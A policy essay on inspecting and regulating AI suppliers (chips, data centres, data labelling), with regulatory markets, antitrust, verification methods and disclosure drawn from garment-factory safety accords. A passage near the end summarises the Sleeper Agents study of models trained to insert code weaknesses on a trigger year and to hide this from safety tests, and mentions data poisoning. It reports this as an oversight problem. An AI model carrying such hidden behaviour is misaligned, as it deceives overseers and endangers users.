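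Governments have permanent staff and some claim to represent everyone at risk. But they also buy AI systems, want their own companies to win and may go easy on political allies. Malaysia, for example, would have little reason to trust a US agency as the only body able to bring a claim.

A council funded by the levy is probably the most workable claimant. Unions, hospitals, network operators and public-interest groups would choose its members, and suppliers would have no vote on its claims. If the council did nothing for, say, 60 days, a government that had joined the agreement could bring a claim itself.

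### Private regulators under public supervision

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed another way to pay for specialist oversight. They cite the Accord and the Alliance as examples of private regulation that depended on contracts for enforcement. Their proposal would give private regulators powers closer to those of the state.

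A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of them, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulator would write the detailed rules, inspect its clients and fine them. If its clients missed the government's target, the regulator could lose its licence.

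Licensed regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but the required result would be the same for everyone. Clark and Hadfield hope that profits would attract engineers whom government agencies can't afford, and that one regulator could hold licences in several countries. For example, a licensed regulator might check neoclouds' customers for half the price of a government inspection.

The main objection is that clients will choose lenient regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Clark and Hadfield themselves treat the agencies as an example of failure.

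They reply that governments would measure results and withdraw the licences of regulators that allowed cheating. A government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose cheating. They admit that this depends on governments being able and willing to act.

Leniency is a bad bargain for a regulator only if:

*extra fees from leniency* < *added chance of losing the licence* × *value of the licence*

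If leniency earns a regulator $5 million a year and its licence is worth $50 million, leniency is unprofitable only if it raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by more than ten percentage points. That is plausible for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to reveal a bad regulator. But an AI disaster might happen once in decades or never, so a lenient regulator could have a perfect record for years. The government would need to stage tests, such as having a fake shell company try to rent chips and seeing whether anyone stopped it.

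There is good evidence that inspectors report more accurately when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them. In an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. But random assignment removes the competition for clients that regulatory markets depend on. A compromise would let companies choose their regulator and have a randomly chosen rival repeat some of that regulator's inspections.

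The proposal suits neoclouds and data-labelling firms better than chip designers. Clark and Hadfield warn that two or three companies are too few to support competing regulators. About five companies design nearly all AI chips, so a government would do better to regulate them directly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its single page asks companies that train and deploy "frontier", or most advanced, models to set up four layers of control:

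- internal controls on dangerous abilities and on models that hack into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord places almost no obligations on Nvidia as a supplier. Its text, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes, is about a company's own models. Nvidia trains some models and would have to control any that counted as frontier models, but it could still sell large numbers of chips to a developer with no controls. Google is also signing as a developer and has no duty under the accord to check who rents its cloud capacity.

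Among the other suppliers, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump fairly described the document as "morally binding", since it does not legally bind the companies. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, so nobody can bring a claim under it and no arbitrator can order a remedy. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor, and no government licence is at risk, as one would be in a regulatory market. Even the Alliance, the Bangladesh Accord's rival, went further than this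 by binding its brands to each other.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies are late, but there is no penalty for missing one.

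Other laws might give the promises some force. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a regulator could accuse a company of deceptive practices if it falsely claimed to follow the accord, and a listed company could face a securities case for misleading investors. The law firm adds that customers and government agencies may copy the four layers into their contracts, which would bind the companies that sign them.

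These routes are unreliable. A deception case punishes a false statement, so a company can reduce its risk by saying less about safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility". The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, but a law limited to those steps would still leave out chip sales, cloud rentals and data work.

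### When suppliers may not refuse together

American law generally allows a company acting alone to choose its customers. But if Nvidia and Google agree to cut off a developer, they risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Judges treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The choice between these tests would largely decide the case, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains for a related plan in which developers would agree to slow down. The law firm thinks a safety purpose is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as merely a restriction on output.

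The Supreme Court has ruled on similar refusals to supply. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. In 1941 the Court ruled the boycott illegal, and said it would have been illegal even if the copying had been against the law. It objected that the guild had set up its own rules and tribunals, like a private government.

In 1961 the Court considered a case against gas companies that refused to supply gas for burners without an industry association's seal of approval. The maker of a rejected burner said the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors, and the Court allowed its case to proceed. Safety arguments also failed in 1978, when a society of engineers claimed that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

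Since 1985 the Supreme Court has mostly treated boycotts as automatically illegal only when the companies involved have market power or control something their competitors need. A joint refusal by Nvidia and Google to supply a developer would work because the developer would have almost no other suppliers, but that lack of alternatives would also make a judge suspicious.

Google's involvement is especially awkward because it competes with the developers it might cut off. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, so it would also gain if one of OpenAI's rivals lost its computing power. Nvidia and AMD would have a better chance under antitrust law's rule of reason if they applied an outside inspector's written standard.

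Agreements between buyers also carry some antitrust risk, since developers that set a common minimum wage for labelling would be agreeing on part of a price. In an encouraging precedent, the Justice Department told the Worker Rights Consortium in 2011 that it did not intend to challenge a plan for universities to require their clothing suppliers to pay a living wage.

Officials have shown little interest in a general antitrust exemption for AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express. Their concern is reasonable because a safety standard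 that only Google and OpenAI could afford to meet would protect both from competition.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that former officials, including Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, think existing law already allows genuine safety work. A 2014 government statement says that companies can normally share technical information about cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, suppliers could probably warn each other about a fake customer, but agreeing to stop sales would be much riskier.

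They could also ask the Justice Department for a letter like the Worker Rights Consortium's. The department's acting antitrust chief has offered to meet any leading developer that has a concern. Such a letter describes only the department's own plans, so a state or a private company could still sue, and a private company that wins can collect three times its losses. A lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

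The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the attorney general has approved. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The president must first find a threat to national defence, which might cover a model that could attack power stations but would hardly cover data labellers' wages.

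The cleanest solution is for Congress to let a regulator order suppliers to stop. Nvidia and Google would then each be obeying the law and wouldn't need to agree with each other. The council's inspector would investigate Alder and send the findings to the regulator. The regulator would decide within days, and Alder could appeal. The council could still take a supplier to arbitration for ignoring the order.

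Without that law, clause 5 would have to be weaker. Each supplier would receive the inspector's findings and decide alone whether to stop selling to Alder. Alder would then need only one large supplier to continue.

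## How could inspectors check hazards that leave no visible trace?

Before the Rana Plaza building collapsed, auditors had visited two of its garment factories, New Wave Style and Phantom Apparel, to check compliance with the code of conduct of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), which a European trade association ran for retailers. The code covers matters such as pay, working hours, child labour and fire exits. An auditor typically interviews workers, reads the payroll and walks through the workshop, but does not calculate how much weight the columns can carry. After the collapse, the BSCI said that its auditors were not structural engineers and relied on the local authorities to approve buildings.

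A brand that heard a factory had passed such an audit could easily assume the building was safe. People could make the same mistake with certificates for AI suppliers, because a data centre can have excellent fire protection and backup power while a customer uses it to run a dangerous experiment.

A qualified engineer would probably have found the fault in Rana Plaza. But auditors of any kind have a financial reason to be lenient when the company they inspect pays them, because if they fail a factory, they may lose next year's fee to a competitor who would have passed it.

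### What happens when someone else pays the auditor

The best evidence on this is the pollution experiment in Gujarat. Pollution is a fair comparison for AI hazards because nobody can see whether a chimney's emissions are just above or just below the legal limit. The state requires heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on this system with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For 233 of the plants, chosen at random, they assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and had independent engineers take repeat readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

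The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Besides the 80% fall in false passes, the new rules led plants to cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The overall improvement was modest, but the researchers changed only the auditing, not the limits or penalties. Because they introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat readings.

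*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The study did not assign auditors at random, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. But the finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which did use random assignment.

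Some proposals for AI suppliers would repeat the old Gujarat system, in which companies chose and paid their own auditors. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* suggests that importers of AI chips should hire private auditors accredited by BIS. BIS would approve each auditor's inspection plan and could penalise an auditor who failed to carry it out. That is a real safeguard, but a data centre in Malaysia, for example, would still choose its own auditor. BIS could fix this cheaply by assigning the auditors, collecting the fees itself and sending a second firm to repeat some of the checks.

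Repeat checks need something that two people can measure separately and compare. The engineers in Gujarat could do this by returning to the same chimney. But if one auditor thinks a model is probably safe and another thinks it probably isn't, a third opinion may not resolve the disagreement.

### Counting chips

A chip is much easier to recheck, since it is either in its rack or it isn't. An inspector also doesn't have to see every chip to find out whether many are missing. Suppose a company's register lists 100,000 chips, but 750 of them have gone. Each random check then has a 99.25% chance of finding the chip in place, and the chance that 400 checks find at least one gap is:

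*P* = 1 − 0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A loss of 750 chips is close to BIS's remote-access threshold of 758 H100s, so 400 checks could reveal a gap that the regulator already considers important. If only 75 chips were missing, the inspector would need about 4,000 checks for the same chance of detecting the loss. A clean sample of 400 is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 750 chips are missing, but it doesn't show that every chip is there.

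The calculation assumes that the checks are random and reliable. The inspector has to choose the serial numbers herself from a complete register, and be able to tell whether each chip is the one on her list. If she noticed only 80% of the missing chips she checked for, her chance of finding at least one would fall to 91%.

The register is currently the weak point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many are in the building today. BIS requires inventory logs only from data centres in a special approval programme. A new register could start at the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips.

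With a register, the inspector could arrive at short notice, ask for a random sample of chips and check their serial numbers against it. She could then confirm that the machines work and have each chip produce an attestation. These checks take longer than reading a label but provide much stronger evidence.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to, for example, an American embassy, where staff would check it and send it back. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056), so a few extra removals would cause little disruption.

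BIS could not do much of this itself. It makes about 1,500 checks a year on the users of all the goods it controls, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald estimates that if private auditors made about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, and visited larger sites more often, they would have a 95% chance of discovering within six months that any given chip had moved. The cost would be about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that includes travel and a written report. But even at ten times that price, the inspections would cost only 0.05% of the chips' price.

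Inspectors who discover that a chip is missing also need to know who is responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a paper trail of every company that has held a chip, so that the last recorded holder has to answer for it if it goes missing. It also argues that random audits would probably find evidence of a large diversion without checking every seller, because a developer needs a great many chips to train a leading model.

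American rules already rely on sampling to establish what a chip can do. Under a January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory must test a representative sample of chips before they are exported to China, according to Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The laboratory certifies that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the licence application, but it does not certify where they end up.

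Inspectors who check only a sample of registered chips can't find unregistered ones, however good the sample is. Similarly, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in Iraq concentrated on particular facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency now also considers a wide range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

### Examining a data centre's security

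A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't detect the theft by checking whether the model is missing and has to examine the defences instead. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the strongest defences might look like.

SL5, or Security Level 5, comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It means protection against the most capable states, which might put the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into a single operation over several years. A non-profit task force wrote the draft with help from security staff at companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

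The draft gives an assessor plenty to examine:

| What the assessor would check | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling of the secure area | A continuous barrier with no gaps |
| Entrances | Two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow an authorised person in |
| People inside | At least two people with the highest clearance at all times, and an escort for anyone without it |
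| Staff records | Repeat background checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on access |
| Racks that run the most sensitive models | Shielding that cuts electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power |
| A sample of AI chips | Memory that the host computer can't read, valid attestation, and refusal to run unsigned firmware |
| Outgoing network connections | A physical limit on how fast data can leave |

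The limit on outgoing data is the closest equivalent to an engineer's load calculation:

*time to copy a model* = *size of the model* ÷ *maximum data rate*

A hypothetical 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. At a billion bits a second, someone could copy it in about four and a half hours. At a million bits a second, copying it would take 185 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. An assessor can measure the data rate with a test transfer, and another assessor should get the same result.

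But the draft lets each organisation set its own limit, according to the size of its models and the threats it expects, so two companies could comply with very different limits. A binding standard would have to set a minimum copying time, such as 180 days, that an arbitrator could apply to both.

The more serious weakness is that the company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the building. Given the results from Gujarat, it would be unwise to rely on their judgment. An outside body should appoint the assessor and have someone else repeat part of the assessment.

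Suppliers also can't yet meet some requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips lack some necessary protections, and that the makers' security designs don't cover physical attacks. They also doubt that private background checks are good enough against this kind of opponent, and think governments may have to help. An assessor could therefore confirm today that a building has the right doors and shielding, but would have to record the chips as still needing fixes.

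### What the chips are computing

An inspector could count the chips and confirm that all 100,000 are in the right building, but the count would be the same whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that a regulator had banned. To learn how the chips are being used, the inspector needs evidence about the workload.

Inspectors can check some of these hazards through attestation, in which a chip identifies itself and signs a statement about the software it has loaded. The inspector compares that statement with an approved version. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain how this could help with safety tests. A developer would run the model in a protected part of the chip during the test, and again when customers used it. Attestation could then show that the model on sale was the one that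 had passed. They think this is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough for agreements between rival states. Attestation also wouldn't show whether the test itself was any good.

Inspectors can learn more from records if they can check them. During training, a developer can regularly save copies of the unfinished model, together with the data and settings for the next stretch of training. An inspector could pick a few stretches at random and run them again. If she gets the same result as the developer, the record of that stretch is probably true. If 1% of the stretches were recorded falsely, 300 random reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

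These records contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust and reporting only whether the results matched. Building one would be difficult, particularly for the United States and China.

An inspector who has verified some of the work can calculate how much is still unexplained:

*unexplained chip-hours* = *total chip-hours* − *verified chip-hours*

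A site with 30,000 H100s has about 263 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 70 million of them at 40% of the chips' peak speed. To rule out a run of that size, the inspector would have to verify at least 193 million chip-hours, or 73% of the total. Even then, she could not rule out smaller runs, or work that the developer had divided between this site and others.

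The two sides' figures won't match exactly even if the developer is honest. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. An agreement would have to set a maximum acceptable difference.

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing cloud providers twice a year by comparing their logs of who used which chips with the bills they sent to customers. Bills are useful evidence because customers have a reason to complain if they are overcharged. Such an audit would establish how much computing power each customer used, but not what they used it for.

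Checking a site's power use is less intrusive than inspecting its training records. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a site that has declared 10,000 should draw about 13 megawatts. If the meter shows 20 megawatts, the inspector has good reason to ask what else is in the building. The comparison is harder at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

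The pattern of power use can also help to identify a workload. An inspector would first read the code for the developer's usual jobs and record how much power the chips drew while running them. After that, she could monitor only the power. A close match with the earlier readings would suggest that the chips were still doing the same kind of work. A large change would be a reason to look at the code again, though the cause might be harmless, such as a new version of the model. Power readings are much weaker evidence if the inspector has not first seen the code.

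Limiting what the chips can do may be easier than working out what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the rest of the data centre. A group like this can answer text questions, because text takes up little space. It can't easily help to train a large model, because the groups would have to keep exchanging far more data than the slow connections can carry. An inspector could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The limits would also affect honest customers, since the connections might be too slow for images or video, and they would need revising as developers got better at training over slow connections.

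### Checking data by its history

Inspectors can detect a large theft of chips by checking a sample, because many chips will be missing. Sampling is a poor way to find tampered training data, since a few hundred documents among a billion can be enough to plant a simple behaviour in a model. Inspectors can learn more from provenance records, which show where each part of a dataset came from, when it was collected and who has changed it since.

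A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can tie such a record to the data. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the fingerprint in the supplier's record matches the one in the developer's training log, the auditor knows that the developer trained on the dataset the supplier described. She still has to trust the description or check some of the sources herself.

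Existing dataset records are poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of them, and that more than half of the licence labels were wrong. A licence is one of the simplest facts to record, so records of who edited a dataset are unlikely to be any better.

Reviewing a sample is more useful for checking ordinary quality. If experienced labellers redo 1,000 items from a batch of 100,000 and disagree with 20 of the original labels, the batch's error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. A contract could require an error rate below 4%, and a second team could repeat the review if the supplier disputed the result.

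Under the draft SL5 standard, data from outside goes into an isolated area, where software looks for signs of tampering. People then review everything the software has flagged, or a large enough sample to see how well it is working. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and say the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated opponents.

An auditor could measure how well a supplier's screening detects tampering by adding harmless test documents to the data. If the screening caught 45 out of 50, she would know it finds roughly 90% of documents like those, though it might do much worse with a kind of tampering she hadn't thought of. She could certify that the supplier had screened the data and kept proper records, but not that the data was clean.

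None of this reveals how a labelling firm treats its staff. Interviews and complaints are still the best evidence of that, as they were for harassment in garment factories.

### Which methods are ready?

Scher and Thiergart rate each method's technical feasibility and estimate how long it would take to implement. The table gives their ratings for methods that apply to chips and workloads, and describes how expensive or inconvenient each would be.

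| Method | What it can establish | Feasibility and time needed | Main cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are there | High, under a year | Inspectors' time and travel | Entry to the data centre |
| Monitoring the entrances | Whether chips come in or go out | High, under two years | Cameras, guards and people to watch | Constant observation of deliveries |
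| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | High, two to four years | Servers, and perhaps more secure chips | Low |
| Limits on connections | That a group of chips can't easily join a large training run | High, under a year | Slower or impossible work for some customers | Checks on cables, but no code |
| Power patterns | Whether the work resembles an approved job | High, under two years | Sensors and repeated code reviews | Temporary access to code |
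| Rerunning parts of the training | Whether the training records are true | Medium, one to five years | A data centre that both sides trust | Full records, though the inspector may see only the result |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip obeys set limits | Medium, two to five years | New hardware for every chip | Physical access to install it |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates. They assume that governments would act with the urgency the United States showed after the 11 September 2001 attacks, so a country acting less urgently would take longer. But companies have developed some of the technology further since their November 2024 report.

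They also assume that the opponent is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, which is why they allow two to four years for location checks. Avellar and Grunewald list the same method among those that could be ready in about one year. The United States and China might want the stronger version of location checks before relying on them in a treaty, but a regulator trying to catch a dishonest reseller could start with the weaker one.

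Avellar and Grunewald's ratings suggest that more intrusive checks usually produce better evidence. They rate visits to a data centre as highly effective but invasive, and export documents as easy to check but not very effective. Signal checks are the main exception, rated as highly effective with little intrusion. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and nobody has yet tested the methods against each other as Duflo and colleagues tested two ways of auditing.

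A regulator should start with the least intrusive checks and visit a site when something looks wrong. It should also visit some sites at random, because otherwise it can't learn how often the checks miss a problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspections often take place at short notice and at random times, which makes a cover-up harder.

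### What a building code supplies

A building code gave the Accord's engineers an agreed limit for each column and a calculation they could repeat after a repair. Parts of the AI supply chain could have rules almost as clear. For example, a rule could require that a chip be at the approved site, or that a data limit give the company 180 days to notice a theft. But there is no agreed point at which the model itself becomes unsafe.

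The number of operations in a training run is the usual substitute for measuring these hazards directly. Scher and Thiergart use it because researchers don't understand the dangers well enough to define them, but expect it to become less useful. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a run well below 10²⁶ may eventually produce a model that would once have needed more. Building codes also set sharp limits, but engineers set them after testing beams until they broke and studying collapsed buildings. There have been too few AI disasters to learn from in the same way.

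A regulator could ask for a safety case, which is a developer's written argument, backed by evidence, that its model is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument depended on keeping the model off the internet, an inspector could check that it was offline. Someone would still have to decide whether the argument was convincing, and competent experts might disagree.

Confirming a repair can be just as hard. When the inspector orders Alder, a hypothetical developer, to isolate its test network, she can check the repair by trying to connect from inside the network to the outside. But if a thief has already copied Alder's model, stronger security will protect the next model without recovering the stolen copy.

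Planted behaviour is even harder to check. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived the standard methods for making models safer, and one of those methods taught some models to hide it better, so that they looked repaired in tests. An inspector who gave a developer 30 days to remove such behaviour would have no agreed test of whether the developer had succeeded. The most convincing repair would be to retrain the model from a copy saved before the tampered data was used, which could cost millions of dollars and would be possible only if the developer had kept its records.

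## What should be published, and what should stay confidential?

H&M inspected the Garib & Garib sweater factory four months before the 2010 fire there. An industry monitoring body had also certified the factory as safe, as Claeson recounts in *Emerging from the Tragedies in Bangladesh* (2015). Brands generally treated such audits as company property, so workers could not check what the inspector had looked at or missed.

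The Accord made inspectors' findings public. AI suppliers could not fully copy this practice. A report that a factory lacks fire doors mostly helps the people inside, but a report of an unfixed security flaw in a data centre also helps anyone who wants to break in.

### What the Accord put online

The 2012 memorandum that PVH signed already required public audits and repair plans, according to Claeson. Under the 2013 Accord, the programme published:

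- a combined list of the factories that signatory brands used, including subcontractors
- each factory's inspection reports
- its corrective action plan, with the hazards, the repairs required and their deadlines
- updates on those repairs, and the names of factories that had fallen behind
- the names of factories that signatory brands could no longer use

An entry for an invented factory, simplified from the Accord's format, might look like this:

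| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Factory | Padma Knitwear, Gazipur, six storeys, 1,150 workers |
| Hazard | Stairwell doors on floors 2 to 6 have locks and would not hold back a fire |
| Repair required | Install fire-rated doors that open without a key |
| Deadline | 30 September 2014 |
| Status in March 2015 | Owner reports the doors installed, engineer has not yet checked |
| Whole factory | 58% of hazards repaired, behind schedule |

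A worker on the fourth floor could compare this entry with the door in front of her. If the old door was still there, she or her union could report that the owner had lied.

Brands that had not signed the Accord could read the same page, which gave them a free inspection report but meant they could no longer use ignorance of the danger as an excuse. The Accord couldn't make them leave an unsafe factory. Gap's own 2012 plan did not commit the company to sharing reports with workers or unions, so, as Claeson points out, Gap could have dropped a dangerous factory without telling the people who worked there.

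The Accord kept confidential which brands bought from which factories and how much they bought. This protected commercial information, but it also meant that a reader who found a locked fire exit in the Accord's published records could not tell which brands the factory supplied. Campaigners could sometimes work it out. In 2015 four labour-rights groups matched H&M's published supplier list to the Accord's repair plans and reported that more than half of H&M's favoured factories still lacked proper fire exits. The brands in the two arbitrations stayed anonymous, so shoppers and investors could not react to the cases.

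This secrecy matters most after a disaster. No company volunteered that it had used the factories at Rana Plaza, Tazreen or Ali Enterprises, a Pakistani factory where a fire killed 259 people. Organisers searched the ruins for clothing labels and photographed them. Some companies still denied responsibility, saying that suppliers had moved the work there without permission. A confidential register of buyers, open to inspectors after an accident, would have settled most of these disputes in a day.

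### Does publication change behaviour?

There is good evidence from American workplaces that publishing penalties can improve compliance. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared what happened around workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried mainly about how their workers would react.

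Publication can also speed up security repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosing a software flaw made the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But attackers can read disclosures too, and the study measured only how quickly vendors fixed the flaws.

The evidence for a famous success of public grading is much less convincing than it first appeared. Los Angeles County has made restaurants display hygiene grades since 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the question with more data and found no good evidence of a reduction. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the numbers before grading began, and illness then fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

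Publication seems to work when it gives someone a reason and a means to act. That limits its effect on AI suppliers, because a developer waiting for scarce chips probably won't leave a cloud provider over one bad report, and most people affected by a dangerous model aren't customers of any company involved. Publicity alone might achieve little, as the Accord's rival, the Alliance, shows. Its heaviest penalty was public expulsion, which Claeson expected to embarrass a company only briefly.

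The OSHA result is still encouraging, because the press releases named companies that had already received a penalty. A regulator could also name AI suppliers it has penalized without revealing technical details.

### Three levels of disclosure

A public report on a data centre could safely include what the inspector checked and whether the site passed. Overdue repairs and sanctions should also be public, but the details of unfixed flaws and customers' workloads should stay confidential. Chip counts fall in between, because a sudden increase can reveal a developer's plans.

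| Information | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the inspection, pass or fail | Everyone | After 14 days |
| Number of serious findings and repair deadlines | Operator and regulator | After 14 days |
| Missed deadlines, refused inspections and orders to stop supply | Everyone | Immediately |
| Technical description of a flaw | Operator, regulator and affected customers | 90 days after a confirmed repair |
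| Number of chips at a site | Regulator | After a year, rounded |
| Customers' workloads and model files | Regulator, only when an investigation needs them | Never |

Suppose an inspector visits an invented neocloud, Delta Compute, on 2 March. She finds that a customer can reach the network that administrators use to control the servers, and could use it to copy another customer's model. Disclosure would go as follows:

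1. On 2 March Delta and the regulator receive the full report. Delta tells affected customers enough to move or encrypt their models.
2. On 16 March the public register shows that Delta failed its security inspection, with one serious finding to repair by 31 May. It doesn't mention the network.
3. On 1 June the repair is unfinished, so the register marks it as overdue.
4. On 20 June a second assessor confirms the repair, and the register shows the date.
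5. On 18 September the regulator publishes the technical description, so that other companies and researchers can learn from it.

If other data centres have the same flaw, the regulator should warn them privately in March and delay step 5 until they have fixed it.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, already does something similar. It normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then waits another 30 days for users to install the fix before publishing the details. Since 2025 it has also announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, about a week after reporting the flaw to the company.

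Even the brief entry of 16 March tells thieves that Delta has a weakness. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up the repair:

*chance of a theft* = 1 − (1 − *daily chance*)^*days open*

As an invented example, suppose that without publicity the repair takes 200 days and the daily chance of a theft is 0.05%. The chance of a theft before the repair is then about 9.5%. If the brief entry raises the daily chance to 0.06% but cuts the repair time to 100 days, that chance falls to 5.8%. If Delta publishes the technical details and the daily chance rises to 1%, the chance of a theft before the repair is 45% even if the repair takes only 60 days. This is why publishing a deadline can reduce the risk while publishing the flaw increases it.

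Companies will be tempted to mark everything confidential. BIS has a sensible rule for public comments. A company that submits business secrets must mark them, cite a legal reason for withholding them and supply a public version. BIS treats a file without the right label as public. An inspection register could work the same way, except that unlabelled security details should stay private until someone has checked them.

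### What suppliers have to report now

Malaysia has announced disclosure rules for data centres but has not yet passed them into law. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said companies planning data centres would have to name the operators and locations and state how many GPUs (AI chips) they were bringing in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would also have to disclose their electricity use. Johari later said the duty to declare GPUs would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

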